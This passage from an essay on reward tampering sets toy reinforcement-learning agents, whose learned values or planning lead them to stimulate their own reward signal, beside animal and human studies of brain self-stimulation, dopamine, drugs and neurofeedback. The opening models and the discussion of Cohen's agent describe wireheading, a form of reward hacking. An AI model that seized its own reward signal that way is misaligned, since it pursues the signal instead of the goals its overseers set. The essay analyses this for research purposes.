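The disagreement becomes easier to judge if we give the example creature three different minds. Suppose first that it has no model of the world and only repeats what its critic has rewarded. It stimulates itself with probability $p$ and otherwise eats. A simple policy-gradient rule changes its tendency to stimulate itself, $\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by an average of

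$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,p(1-p)(1-0.6)$$

per step. If $p$ is exactly 0, nothing ever changes, however large the reward would have been. If $p$ is small but positive, the change is slow at first and then accelerates. With $\alpha = 0.1$, and ignoring chance variation, a creature that starts by stimulating itself on 1% of steps reaches 50% after about 2,700 steps. Starting from 0.1%, it takes about 25,000. Turner is right that this creature never needs a thought about reward. But exploration can still lead it to stimulate itself almost all the time, as a habit, and it will do so without wanting the signal in any sense that would help it find a new way to get it.

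A creature with a more flexible mind needs a model of its world. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from its policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings, which is closer to an animal's situation. But Richens and colleagues define the environment without its reward function, so their theorem implies that a capable creature will model berries and levers, though not necessarily its own reward signal.

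Now suppose the creature's model has no variable for the signal. The creature imagines the outcome of each plan and scores it with its value predictor, which gives 0.6 to food and 0 to a lever it has never pressed, so it has no reason to press the lever. If it does so by accident, it receives an unexpected signal of 1, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the lever's value rises to 0.1. After nine presses the value is about 0.61, and the creature prefers the lever to food. It can then plan ways to reach the lever, such as walking around a fence. It still wants the lever and not the signal. A drug that had the same effect on its critic would not interest it, because nothing in its model connects the drug to the lever.

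*AGI and Wireheading*, a post on a forum run by the company Numenta, claims that a single experience of wireheading is enough to turn a weak, theoretical attraction into an addiction. For the creature, this would require a learning rate above 0.6. That may be possible for an unusually intense experience, but it is a strong assumption about how fast values change.

Finally, suppose that the model does include the signal. The creature can now infer that the lever and the drug would both raise it, without having tried either. What it does with this knowledge depends on how it scores plans. Let $w$ be the weight it gives to the predicted signal, with the rest going to the values it has learned for things in the world. For a single step,

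$$\text{eating} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.6w = 0.6, \qquad \text{stimulation} = 0(1-w) + 1w = w.$$

If $w = 1$, this is Cohen's agent, and it stimulates itself at the first opportunity. If $w = 0$, it knows all about the signal but doesn't care about it. If $w = 0.2$, it has something like Byrnes's weak drive, which could decide between two otherwise equal plans, but it would not give up food unless $w$ exceeded 0.6.

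This last creature can know what the lever would do without having tried it, so a lack of exploration no longer protects it if $w$ is high. If $w$ is low, it can avoid the lever because it foresees that trying it would change its values.

### What rats learn about stimulation

An animal that works to stimulate its own dopamine neurons might want the stimulation as an outcome, or it might only be repeating an action that the stimulation has strengthened. Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities, reported in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation frequency*.

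They used 11 rats whose dopamine neurons fired in response to blue light from fibres in the brain. When something unexpected happens, these neurons normally fire about 10 to 20 times per second (hertz) for less than a second. Neuroscientists call this burst a prediction error, and it corresponds roughly to the error in the learning rule above. Six rats received one-second trains of light at 20 hertz, close to the natural rate. The other five received one-second trains at 50 hertz, which is faster than natural but typical of self-stimulation studies.

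The rats first learned that one sound, such as a click, came with sugar pellets and another, such as white noise, came with stimulation. They then learned to press one lever for pellets and a different one for stimulation. At first every press produced a reward, then on average one in five did, and then one in ten. In the final test the experimenters played the sounds and let the rats press either lever, but delivered no rewards. If a rat has a specific idea of what a sound predicts, the sound should make the rat press the lever for that reward. If the sound has only acquired general value, the rat should press both levers more.

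| | 20 hertz | 50 hertz |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing when few presses paid off | Strong for pellets, weak for stimulation | Strong for both |
| Effect of the pellet sound | More presses on the pellet lever | More presses on the pellet lever |
| Effect of the stimulation sound | No increase on either lever | More presses on the stimulation lever |

The weaker stimulation still had an effect, since the same rats poked their noses into a port a very large number of times when every response produced it. In another experiment, nine rats learned that two lights predicted two kinds of food. Millard and colleagues then added new sounds, which rats would normally ignore because the lights already predicted the food. When 20-hertz stimulation accompanied one of the foods, the rats did learn about the sound paired with that food. When the experimenters later made the rats ill after eating that food,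 they responded less to the sound, so the stimulation had taught them to expect a particular food rather than made the sound attractive in itself.

Both frequencies produced about the same number of nerve impulses, but the higher frequency produced them closer together and released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation. Food released dopamine for longer than either frequency did.

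When the signal was close to its natural strength, it acted as Turner describes. It strengthened the rats' actions and associations, but they would not work hard to get it. The stronger signal became a distinct outcome that the rats wanted alongside sugar. In this, they resembled the creature that comes to want the lever. The test did not require the rats to know that this outcome was their own reward signal, or to recognise the same signal from another source. Millard and colleagues suggest that people with addictions may similarly seek a specific sensory experience.

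The groups were small, although the 20-hertz result held up in a new set of rats. A dopamine burst also differs from the critic's output. If the burst is a prediction error, it measures how far reward departed from expectation, so by triggering it the experimenters may have bypassed the critic and acted directly on the learning process. In *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement* (2024), rats whose stimulation came with a sensory cue made many more unrewarded extra nose pokes than rats that received stimulation alone, so even an animal with direct access to its dopamine neurons responds partly to events outside its head.

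## What happens when animals and people can stimulate their own reward circuits?

Since the 1950s, researchers and doctors have given animals and people direct access to their own reward circuits through electrodes, light and drugs. James Olds discovered by accident that a rat would seek out electrical stimulation of its brain. He had put a rat with an implanted electrode in an open enclosure and was using a hand-held button to send it quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last burst. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the discovery, and rats were soon pressing levers to deliver the current themselves.

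Some self-stimulating rats starved themselves in experiments that offered food for only a short part of each day, but many rats kept eating even in those experiments. Later accounts have exaggerated the effect. ENS Lyon, a French university, tells students in a teaching sheet that a rat that discovers the lever stimulates itself nonstop and no longer takes the time to eat. Popular accounts often add that the rats always stimulate themselves to death.

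### What rats do for an electrode

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the basic test. A rat in a small box could step on a pedal that sent up to half a second of current into its brain. Because the pedal lay in front of the only opening, a rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour even when it did nothing, and about five times an hour or less after that. If the current was rewarding, the rat pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. At the most effective sites, rats reached 7,000 presses an hour. Stimulating most other parts of the brain is much less rewarding. In an early survey of 76 points in the midbrain and forebrain, rats worked to stimulate 36 and avoided stimulation at 11, while stimulating the other 29 had no effect on motivation.

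Olds considered whether the pressing was just a compulsion brought on by a small, closed box, so he had hungry rats run a maze for the current. By the end of the test they ran as fast as rats that ran for food. Their first run of each day, before they had received any stimulation that day, took over 100 seconds on average on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth, so they were running towards something they remembered. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next few bursts of stimulation. Well-fed rats put up with far more painful shocks for this than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal.

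How long a rat kept going depended on where its electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. A rat with an electrode further forward, in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the whole day, seemingly because it had had enough. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook caption, says "some" of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, so it is a fairer summary than the teaching sheet. *Brain stimulation and reward* (1979), a review of the first 25 years of this research, describes animals as stimulating themselves "sometimes to the point of exhaustion".

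At some sites, the state of the body still affected how much rats pressed. At one current, a rat pressed three times as often when hungry as when full, but hunger made no difference at any other current. Olds castrated another rat and gave it testosterone injections. It worked for a weak current when its testosterone was high, and ignored a current more than three times as strong when its testosterone was low. At sites where hunger made rats press more, testosterone tended to make them press less, and vice versa. The earlier classification treated an electrode as something that raises the reward signal regardless of what the critic's rule would have produced. These electrodes fit that description imperfectly, because the body's state still affected how rewarding the current was.

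Rats do not always choose the strongest current. Purdue University Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* shows the records of two rats that each had two levers. Both levers delivered the same burst, but one slightly raised the current for the next burst and the other slightly lowered it. Over sessions of six and four hours, the rats switched between the levers often enough to keep the current within a fairly narrow range. If the reward signal kept growing with the current, an agent that only wanted the largest signal would have pressed the lever that raised the current until it reached the maximum. But the signal may not keep growing in a brain. Olds found that at some sites in the hypothalamus, a stronger current spread into neighbouring tissue where stimulation was unpleasant, and the rats pressed less.

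### When stimulation competes with food

The story that rats will starve for brain stimulation goes back to two experiments from 1965. In *Effects of Rewarding Septal and Hypothalamic Stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats a short period each day to press for food or stimulation. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept choosing stimulation while they starved. Spies made hungry rats choose between the two on each trial, and only those with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus preferred stimulation.

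Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested whether this preference was specific to food. They implanted electrodes in 22 rats and kept the 16 that pressed readily for stimulation. Each rat could get water only by pressing a lever during one half-hour session a day. Once its drinking was steady, the experimenters switched on a second lever that delivered stimulation and left both on for four daily sessions. After a two-week break, they repeated the procedure with food.

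Eight rats almost completely neglected water when they could have stimulation instead. The same eight neglected food. The other eight went on pressing for both, and not one rat gave up food but not water, or water but not food. The position of the electrode separated the two groups perfectly:

| Where the electrode ended | Rats that gave up food and water | Rats that kept eating and drinking |
|---|---|---|
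| Medial forebrain bundle (a dense tract of reward-related fibres) | 7 | 0 |
| Ventral tegmental area | 1 | 0 |
| Around the lateral hypothalamus, outside the bundle | 0 | 3 |
| Diagonal band of Broca | 0 | 3 |
| Preoptic area | 0 | 2 |

The rats that gave up food had also pressed faster for stimulation before they had to choose between the two. Rossi and Stutz therefore could not tell whether the site itself mattered or only the strength of the reward it produced.

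One possible explanation was that the current made the rats feel full. Spies had suggested something like this. It would be input tampering, as described earlier, because the critic would receive a false signal that the rat had eaten. Rossi and Stutz tested this explanation by recording each rat's pattern of presses on magnetic tape during the competition. Later they played the tape back, so that the rat received the same stimulation at the same times without pressing for it, while only the food or water lever worked. The rats pressed for food and water about as much as they normally did. This showed that they were still hungry during the stimulation, and had passed up food because they preferred the stimulation.

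The schedule and the outcome were both very different in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation* (Valenstein and Beer, 1964), in which one rat could stimulate itself at any time of day or night for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 42,000 a day and 840,000 in all. The experimenters ended the test, and saw no sign that the rat would have stopped by itself. But a rat cannot live for 20 days without water, so it must have left the lever often enough to drink, and it very probably ate as well.

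The schedule matters partly because it determines how much of its stimulation time a rat must give up to eat. Suppose a rat needs 20 minutes to eat a day's food. If food and stimulation are available only during a daily half-hour session, eating would take up two-thirds of that time. If both are available around the clock, it would take up about 1.4%. The schedule also affects whether a rat can eat when it stops pressing. Olds's rat slept after 26 hours of pressing, and a rat that wakes up next to food can eat before it starts again. A rat that presses throughout a half-hour session has nothing to eat for the next twenty-three and a half hours.

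These experiments support the claim that rats with electrodes in certain brain areas will choose stimulation over food in a short daily session, even when they are very hungry, and can starve if the experiment continues. They do not show that a rat will starve when food is always available. Even under the harsh schedule, half of Rossi and Stutz's rats kept eating, although the rats had been selected for their readiness to press for stimulation.

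### Pressing through pain

Electric current activates every kind of nerve cell near the electrode's tip, but light can activate dopamine neurons alone if researchers have made those neurons sensitive to it. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that mice quickly learned to press a lever for this light, although they received no other reward. Mice that press for food slow down as they fill up, but these mice did not. When the experimenters changed the number of presses needed for each burst of light, the mice changed their rate of pressing to match, as if trying to keep the stimulation coming at a certain pace.

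However, *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* (Ilango, Kesner and colleagues, 2014) reports that mice that had learned to press for light soon pressed less when the light no longer came. Persisting when an action is no longer rewarded is different from persisting when it causes pain, which researchers usually test with electric shocks to the feet.

*Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* describes a typical version of the test. Mice first learned to poke their noses into a hole to get bursts of light that stimulated their dopamine neurons. Then, for one hour a day over three days, every third burst came with a half-second shock. Some mice quickly cut back, while others carried on despite the shocks. The two groups had taken different amounts of stimulation, and the paper suggests that this history may have influenced how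 they responded to punishment. But in an earlier test, both groups had been willing to make a similar number of pokes for a single burst, so how hard a mouse would work for stimulation did not predict whether it would keep seeking it despite the shocks.

Pascoli and colleagues established this kind of test with light in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (2015). In *Stochastic Synaptic Plasticity Underlying Compulsion in a Model of Addiction* (2018), they found that roughly 60% of mice persevered and the rest largely gave up, even though the mice were genetically very similar.

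Fewer mice persist for cocaine than for direct stimulation. In *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, mice pressed a lever for intravenous cocaine over 12 daily sessions of up to five hours. The experimenters then punished every third dose with a shock of the same strength and length as in the superior colliculus study, and used a light to warn the mice when it was coming. Of the 35 mice, 8 (about 23%) persisted despite the shocks. This doesn't show that direct stimulation is more than twice as compelling as cocaine, because the procedures differed in other ways too, including the length of training and the warning light.

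The percentages also depend on how researchers divide the animals. In the superior colliculus study, a clustering program sorted the mice by how often they poked the hole, how many of those pokes had no effect and how much stimulation they received. Such a program can produce two groups even if the animals differ only by degree. Also, only one in three rewards came with a shock, so the mice that carried on were putting up with occasional pain for stimulation that was usually painless.

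### Drugs when something else is on offer

In many classic drug experiments, animals could do little except take the drug because the cage contained little apart from a lever. Most animals outside a laboratory have alternatives. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats a choice between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and a rat that took one had to go without the other. Of these rats, 94% preferred the sweet water, and larger doses of cocaine did not change this preference.

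Saccharin has no calories, so by the earlier classification it can be a form of input tampering, and the rats may have been choosing between two ways of misleading the critic. But they made the same choice when the water contained sucrose, which does have calories, so they preferred sweetness whether or not it brought energy.

*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010) measured how strongly rats preferred sweet water to cocaine. Eleven rats first settled into choosing sweet water when each reward required two lever presses. The experimenters then increased the presses required for sweet water in stages, up to 16 times the number for cocaine, until each rat switched. The ratio at which a rat chose both rewards equally often measures how much more it valued the sweet water. For most rats, cocaine ranked close to the weakest sweet solutions. The researchers also reviewed five years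 of their own experiments and found that, even among the rats with the heaviest past use, fewer than 15% kept choosing cocaine. Those few did so even when they were hungry and could have chosen sugar instead.

However, *Sugar addiction*, a review, reports that rodents appear less motivated by sugar than by cocaine or heroin when researchers measure how hard they will work for each. It also notes that animals often seek sugar intensely only after experimenters deprive them of food. These findings can be consistent with the choice experiments, because the two methods measure different things. A rat may work very hard for cocaine when nothing else is available, and still give it up when taking it means losing something sweet. The choice experiments are the better guide to how often an organism will tamper when it has other things to do.

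Social contact can also compete with drugs. *Differential Effects of Accumbens Core vs. Shell Lesions* describes earlier experiments in which rats received cocaine in one compartment of a box and came to prefer that compartment. The rats then spent just four 15-minute periods with another male rat in a different compartment. Their preference switched to the second compartment, even though the cocaine training continued.

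Venniro, Shaham and colleagues gave rats a more direct choice in *Volitional Social Interaction Prevents Drug Addiction in Rat Models* (2018). As *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* explains, the rats first lived in pairs. One rat of each pair then learned to press for access to the other, and later had to choose between its partner and a dose of a drug. *What does a dollar mean to you?* describes a 2021 study by the same group in which every rat chose company over cocaine every time, unless the experimenters delayed the meeting considerably or punished the rat for choosing it. According to *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors*, rewarding contact protects even rats with long experience of drugs, while isolation and defeat by other rats generally lead to more drug-taking.

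*Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* connects these results to self-stimulation. Rats would press for access to young rats. The researchers identified neurons that became active during these meetings and found that rats would also work to have those neurons stimulated artificially. So both company and direct stimulation can reward a rat, and company probably attracts a drug-taking rat through much the same circuits as the drug.

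Surveys suggest that most people who try a drug do not become dependent on it either. Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994), in *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants*, used interviews with Americans aged 15 to 54 to estimate what share of those who had ever used each drug had at some point been dependent on it:

| Drug | Share of users who had become dependent |
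|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% |
| Heroin | 23% |
| Cocaine | 17% |
| Alcohol | 15% |
| Cannabis | 9% |

The figure for cocaine is close to the share of rats that kept choosing it, but the two aren't directly comparable because the survey included people who had tried cocaine once or twice, whereas the rats had taken it many times. Among people who use a drug heavily for months, the share who become dependent must be higher. The intensity of the experience is also a poor basis for judging a drug, since cigarettes were the most common route to dependence in the survey.

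### People with electrodes

The psychiatrist Robert Heath began putting electrodes into the brains of patients in New Orleans in the 1950s. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two men who could stimulate several sites in their own brains by pressing buttons. Heath concluded that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One of the men most often pressed a button that made him irritable. He explained that the current made him feel close to recalling a memory, and he kept pressing to try to recall it. Rats can't explain why they press, so how often they press is a poor guide to how much they enjoy it.

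Heath's best-known patient was a young gay man whom he called B-19. *Septal Stimulation for the Initiation of Heterosexual Behavior in a Homosexual Male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) describes part of his treatment. When B-19 controlled the button, he pressed it as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session, and he protested when the researchers disconnected him. The treatment was intended to make him heterosexual, and the researchers arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute while they recorded his brain activity. Critics object to that aim and question whether psychiatric patients who depended on Heath for their care could freely refuse such experiments. The reports are also weak scientific evidence, because they cover a few very ill people, have no comparison group, and come from a researcher who was committed to the treatment.

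The clearest case of compulsive self-stimulation in a person comes from ordinary medical care. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus and a stimulator she could control herself, which gave her erotic sensations. According to a passage in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. In the last two years of this, she also had frequent attacks of anxiety and was at times almost completely inactive.

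Sometimes she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. Her requests suggest that at least some of the time she judged her own behaviour harmful and tried to get other people to stop her, because nothing in her body did. She therefore seems different from the heroin users Gordon Seidoh Worley describes, who knowingly chose to feel good because they wanted to, though from the outside she might have looked the same.

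Portenoy and colleagues concluded that the case establishes the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation. One woman's case does show that such addiction can happen, but not how often. Mind Hacks mentions a similar report from 2005, about a man with an electrode near the centre of his brain, but doctors publish cases like these because they are unusual.

Doctors now treat several conditions with deep brain stimulation, which usually runs continuously at a setting that a clinician has chosen. They have begun to target the medial forebrain bundle, the tract that Rossi and Stutz's rats gave up food to stimulate. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* discusses stimulating this tract in people with depression that other treatments have not helped, and how research on self-stimulating rodents might explain the relief it brings. Unlike the rats, the patients do not have to press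 anything to get each burst, so steady stimulation cannot strengthen a habit of pressing, and it leaves them free to eat, work and see friends while it is on.

Strong pleasure is also not routine. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* notes that about two-thirds of the contacts on an electrode produce no noticeable change in mood when clinicians test them. The others may produce smiles, laughter or panic. Clinicians can use these reactions to help choose a setting, though nobody yet knows how well the reactions predict later benefit.

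*Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 patients. Seven had experienced unusually high spirits and energy, typically for about two days after a clinician raised the stimulation voltage. Most enjoyed these periods and wished they had lasted longer, but two also found them a bit "too much". Clinicians may see the same effect as a problem to correct. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024) describes a 73-year-old man whose mood rose when doctors stimulated his brain to treat Parkinson's disease, and classifies the change as an unwanted psychiatric effect.

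Patients and doctors can disagree about how much stimulation is enough. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) describes a man who received stimulation of the nucleus accumbens for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Unlike the woman with the thalamic electrode, he could not adjust the stimulation himself. Higher voltages made him happier, until the feeling became overwhelming. A moderate setting relieved his symptoms, but he later asked his doctors to turn it up so that he could feel happier still. They refused because the device was meant to treat his illness, and he was already well enough without the extra happiness.

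## Can an organism reward itself by thought alone?

The rats and patients with electrodes needed a device to reach their reward circuits. If thoughts and memories can also trigger reward signals, as Barto holds, an organism might raise its own reward signal just by thinking of something pleasant. People can do this to some extent, since they enjoy daydreams. But hardly anyone gives up meals to daydream, so something must limit how much reward a thought can produce, or how well people can choose thoughts that produce it.

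### Pleasure without accomplishment

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, warns that if we could "seize control of our pleasure systems", we could have the pleasure of success without accomplishing anything. He titled that part of the book "Self-knowledge is dangerous", and he suggests that our limited view of our own minds partly protects us.

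In *Gerrymandering*, a later section of the book, Minsky explains how satisfaction can be separate from accomplishment. In very simple animals, the two are virtually the same, because satisfaction means little more than meeting basic needs. In a human brain, many layers of machinery lie between the parts that deal with bodily needs and the parts that recognise an intellectual achievement. Even real success doesn't satisfy an ambitious person for long. In *Enjoying Discomfort*, Minsky observes that the pleasure fades as other problems come to mind, and he thinks this is just as well, because otherwise nothing would get done.

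Davies (2008), in *Controlling Pleasure*, imagines having a button on his chest that gives him the reward for an accomplishment, and says he would refuse it because it conflicts with his values. He also argues that evolution must have kept the pleasure system out of reach of the parts of the mind that make decisions. This protection differs from Minsky's. Showing people the activity of their own reward circuits should help them reward themselves if they merely don't know which thoughts would work, but not if their decisions cannot affect those circuits.

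### Why daydreams pay so little

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks people already have much of the control that worried Minsky, and he calls what they produce "endogenous reward". In his view, the cortex evaluates rewarding things and can also directly activate whatever brain centres create reward. He argues that memories, fantasies and plans must generate reward, or they could not compete for our attention. We call this reward an emotion when it is conspicuous, and may describe it as interest or importance when it is less so.

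According to Ainslie, people don't reward themselves constantly because endogenous reward depends on appetite, which takes time to build. Someone who takes the reward at will takes it too early and gets little from it, like a reader who turns straight to the last page of a detective novel. Events outside our control make us wait. Football fans can imagine a goal whenever they like, but they can't decide when their team will score, so their appetite has had a long time to build when a real goal comes. On this account, the goal gives the fans an occasion to reward themselves and is not rewarding in itself.

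People could in principle make themselves wait, but Ainslie argues that the way they discount the future makes this difficult. In his hyperbolic formula, a reward of size $A$ after a delay $D$ has a present value of

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD},$$

where $k$ measures impatience. Suppose $k$ is 2 per hour, and a daydream is worth 2 after an hour's wait but 20 after four hours. At the start, four hourly daydreams have a total present value of $\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{2}{5}+\tfrac{2}{7}+\tfrac{2}{9} \approx 1.57$, and a single daydream after four hours has a value of $\tfrac{20}{9} \approx 2.22$. The person therefore plans to wait. An hour later, the first small daydream is available immediately, so the hourly plan is worth about 3.35 and waiting is worth only 2.86. The person gives in, and if this happens every time they get 8 over the four hours instead of 20. The exponential discounting in the earlier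 examples would not reverse the plan, because an hour's delay reduces every value by the same factor.

Fading rewards also change what the example creature should do. The proof that an agent should always tamper depends on tampering yielding the maximum reward every time. Suppose the creature can produce a signal of 1 by thought, but each repetition halves the effect. Repeating the thought forever returns $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.5) \approx 1.82$, far less than the 6 it gets from always eating. Its best plan is to have the thought once and then always eat, for a return of $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$. If the effect recovered between meals, the creature would benefit from repeating the thought occasionally.

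One objection to Ainslie's theory is that emotions seem involuntary. Nobody decides to be frightened by a snake, and the usual explanation is that fear is a reflex that experience can attach to new triggers. Ainslie replies that involuntary mental processes also depend on reward, and that conditioning only supplies information about what is coming. He thinks a process can seem involuntary when its reward arrives within a fraction of a second, because hyperbolic discounting makes such a quick reward very hard to refuse.

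Unpleasant emotions are harder to explain, since people who could choose their own rewards would presumably not choose grief. Ainslie (1992), in *Picoeconomics*, suggests that pain offers brief, intense and immediate rewards that compete with whatever else is available. Attending to a sore tooth would then be like scratching an itch, which is hard to resist even though it leaves the person worse off. But if pleasant thoughts hold our attention because they are rewarding, and painful ones because they are briefly rewarding, it isn't clear what observation would count against the theory.

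There is also a simpler explanation of why daydreams lose their force. A daydream about success may raise the value predictor's forecast, but no success follows, so the predictor would gradually learn to ignore the daydream, as an animal learns to ignore the rattle of an empty food bowl. The two explanations predict different results after a rest. If Ainslie is right, a person who gives up a favourite fantasy for a month should enjoy it much more afterwards, whereas under the simpler explanation nothing in that month would raise the forecast again. People's enjoyment of fiction seems to support Ainslie, because they go on enjoying new novels long after they have learned that nothing in them will come true.

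### Mice that raised their own dopamine

In *Reinforcement learning links spontaneous cortical dopamine impulses to reward*, Foo, Lozada and colleagues (2021) tested whether mice could change their own dopamine levels without a drug or an electrode. They implanted the mice's brains with cells whose fluorescence changed in response to dopamine, and watched the cells with a microscope through a thinned patch of skull. The mice stood on a running disk with their heads held still. Even when nothing was happening, their dopamine rose in brief pulses about once every 140 seconds.

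On the first day, the mice had only a dry spout to lick. On the next two days, nine of them got a drop of sugar water whenever their dopamine rose above a threshold. Each drop raised the threshold slightly, and the threshold fell again if the mouse earned nothing, so a mouse had to keep raising its dopamine higher to keep getting sugar water. The mice got no light or sound cues to show how they were doing.

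The first hour-long training session had little effect. During the second, the background level of dopamine rose, and the pulses became larger and more frequent. They lasted 43 seconds on average, compared with 12 in untrained mice. They also began about 5 seconds before the mouse started to lick, whereas on the first day they had begun about 11 seconds after. Three other mice received sugar at random times and showed none of these increases, so the sugar alone probably did not cause them.

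When the experimenters stopped the sugar on the fourth day, the rise in dopamine disappeared. Three mice that they tested further raised their dopamine again when the sugar returned, and stopped when the experimenters removed it again. The mice therefore seem to have raised their dopamine to get sugar. If they had found the dopamine rewarding in itself, they would probably have kept raising it once they knew how.

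But Foo and colleagues measured dopamine in a part of the cortex that handles touch. The neurons that supply dopamine there don't extend to the striatum, the deeper region that most research on dopamine and reward focuses on. The mice may have learned to control dopamine in the cortex without affecting the reward signals it carries elsewhere in the brain. In an essay for Neuroscience News, one of the researchers writes that the team still has to connect its findings with the regions known to signal with dopamine.

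The experiment also doesn't prove that the mice raised their dopamine by thought alone. Foo and colleagues, who conclude that mice can sense their own dopamine level, found that running and licking did not explain the pulses, but they recorded no other movements. A mouse might have raised its dopamine by tensing its face or changing its breathing.

*Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (2023) examined dopamine in the striatum of mice exploring without an external reward. The researchers divided the mice's behaviour into short movements and built a learning model that chose each movement to obtain as much dopamine as possible. The model reproduced the mice's behaviour, which suggests that mice may act to increase their own dopamine even when no external reward is available. In the model, dopamine also makes the next choice more variable, which would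 help keep a mouse from endlessly repeating one rewarding movement. The learner influences its dopamine through movements, not thoughts. As Turner's argument would predict, dopamine could also strengthen those movements without the mouse wanting dopamine.

### People who watched their own midbrain

People can report what they are thinking, so experiments on them are a better test of thought alone. In their paper *Cognitive Neurostimulation*, MacInnes, Dickerson and colleagues (2016) studied the ventral tegmental area, a small part of the midbrain that is a major source of dopamine. Participants in a brain scanner tried to make themselves feel motivated for 20 seconds at a time, using whatever thoughts they liked. At first, these efforts did not reliably activate the area.

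One group then saw a picture of a thermometer that rose and fell with activity in the ventral tegmental area. They used it to learn which thoughts raised the activity, and they could still raise it after the thermometer was removed. MacInnes and colleagues compared them with people who saw false feedback, no feedback, or feedback from the nucleus accumbens. None of these groups learned to sustain activity in the target areas. According to Duke Today's *Self-Motivation Can Help Tune Your Brain* (2016), successful participants imagined, for example, encouragement from a parent or coach, or situations in which their efforts succeeded.

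In Scientific American's *Training the Brain's Motivation Center*, one participant reported that thinking "I can do this!" or imagining winning a million dollars hardly moved the bar on the screen, but picturing a run in front of a cheering crowd raised it sharply. The experiment supports Minsky's view that ignorance helps protect us, since the participants could already activate the brain area but did not know which thoughts would do it.

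Other results suggest that this ignorance is far from complete. In the same article, some people in the comparison groups succeeded without the thermometer. In *Neurofeedback-mediated self-regulation of the dopaminergic midbrain* (2013), 15 people received accurate feedback and 17 received feedback that moved the wrong way, but both groups had already raised their midbrain activity by imagining rewarding scenes before they saw any feedback. The instructions may explain the difference from MacInnes and colleagues' results, because imagining a reward differs from trying to feel motivated. In *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation* (2022), for example, the experimenters suggested thinking of tasty food, achievements, time with friends or romance.

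It is unclear what the participants gained from the extra activity. The scanner detects changes in blood oxygen, not dopamine, so it cannot show how much dopamine reached the rest of the brain. MacInnes also told Scientific American that there might be no clear feeling associated with the activation. If so, someone could raise activity in part of their reward circuit without experiencing anything they would want to repeat. The participants were also following instructions, so we cannot tell from the study whether they would have chosen to do this in their own time, or instead of something useful.

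Duke Today reports that the team had not tested whether the training changed anyone's behaviour. Duke University began a larger trial, *MRI Neurofeedback and Brain Circuits Related to Motivation in Healthy Participants*, in 2023 and planned to enrol 190 people. According to TrialX, a site that lists clinical trials, the researchers want to relate self-produced midbrain activity to memory, effort and decisions.

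*Co-Boost*, the plan for a trial of a new treatment for cocaine addiction, describes a pilot study in which regular cocaine users learned to raise their midbrain activity with pleasant thoughts unrelated to drugs, about as well as other people did. Users with stronger cravings and heavier lifetime use did worse. Long use of cocaine may weaken the ability to find reward in ordinary thoughts, or people who lack that ability may be more drawn to cocaine. The study can't distinguish these possibilities. After a single training session, participants could not repeat the effect without feedback.

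### Joy in meditation

Some Buddhist meditators claim they can produce intense joy at will. They practise eight states of deep concentration called jhanas, and describe the first as bringing physical pleasure "better than sexual orgasm". *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* (Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues, 2013) reports the brain activity of one such meditator, a 53-year-old man with about 6,000 hours of practice. He compared the second jhana to opening a birthday present and finding exactly what he most wanted.

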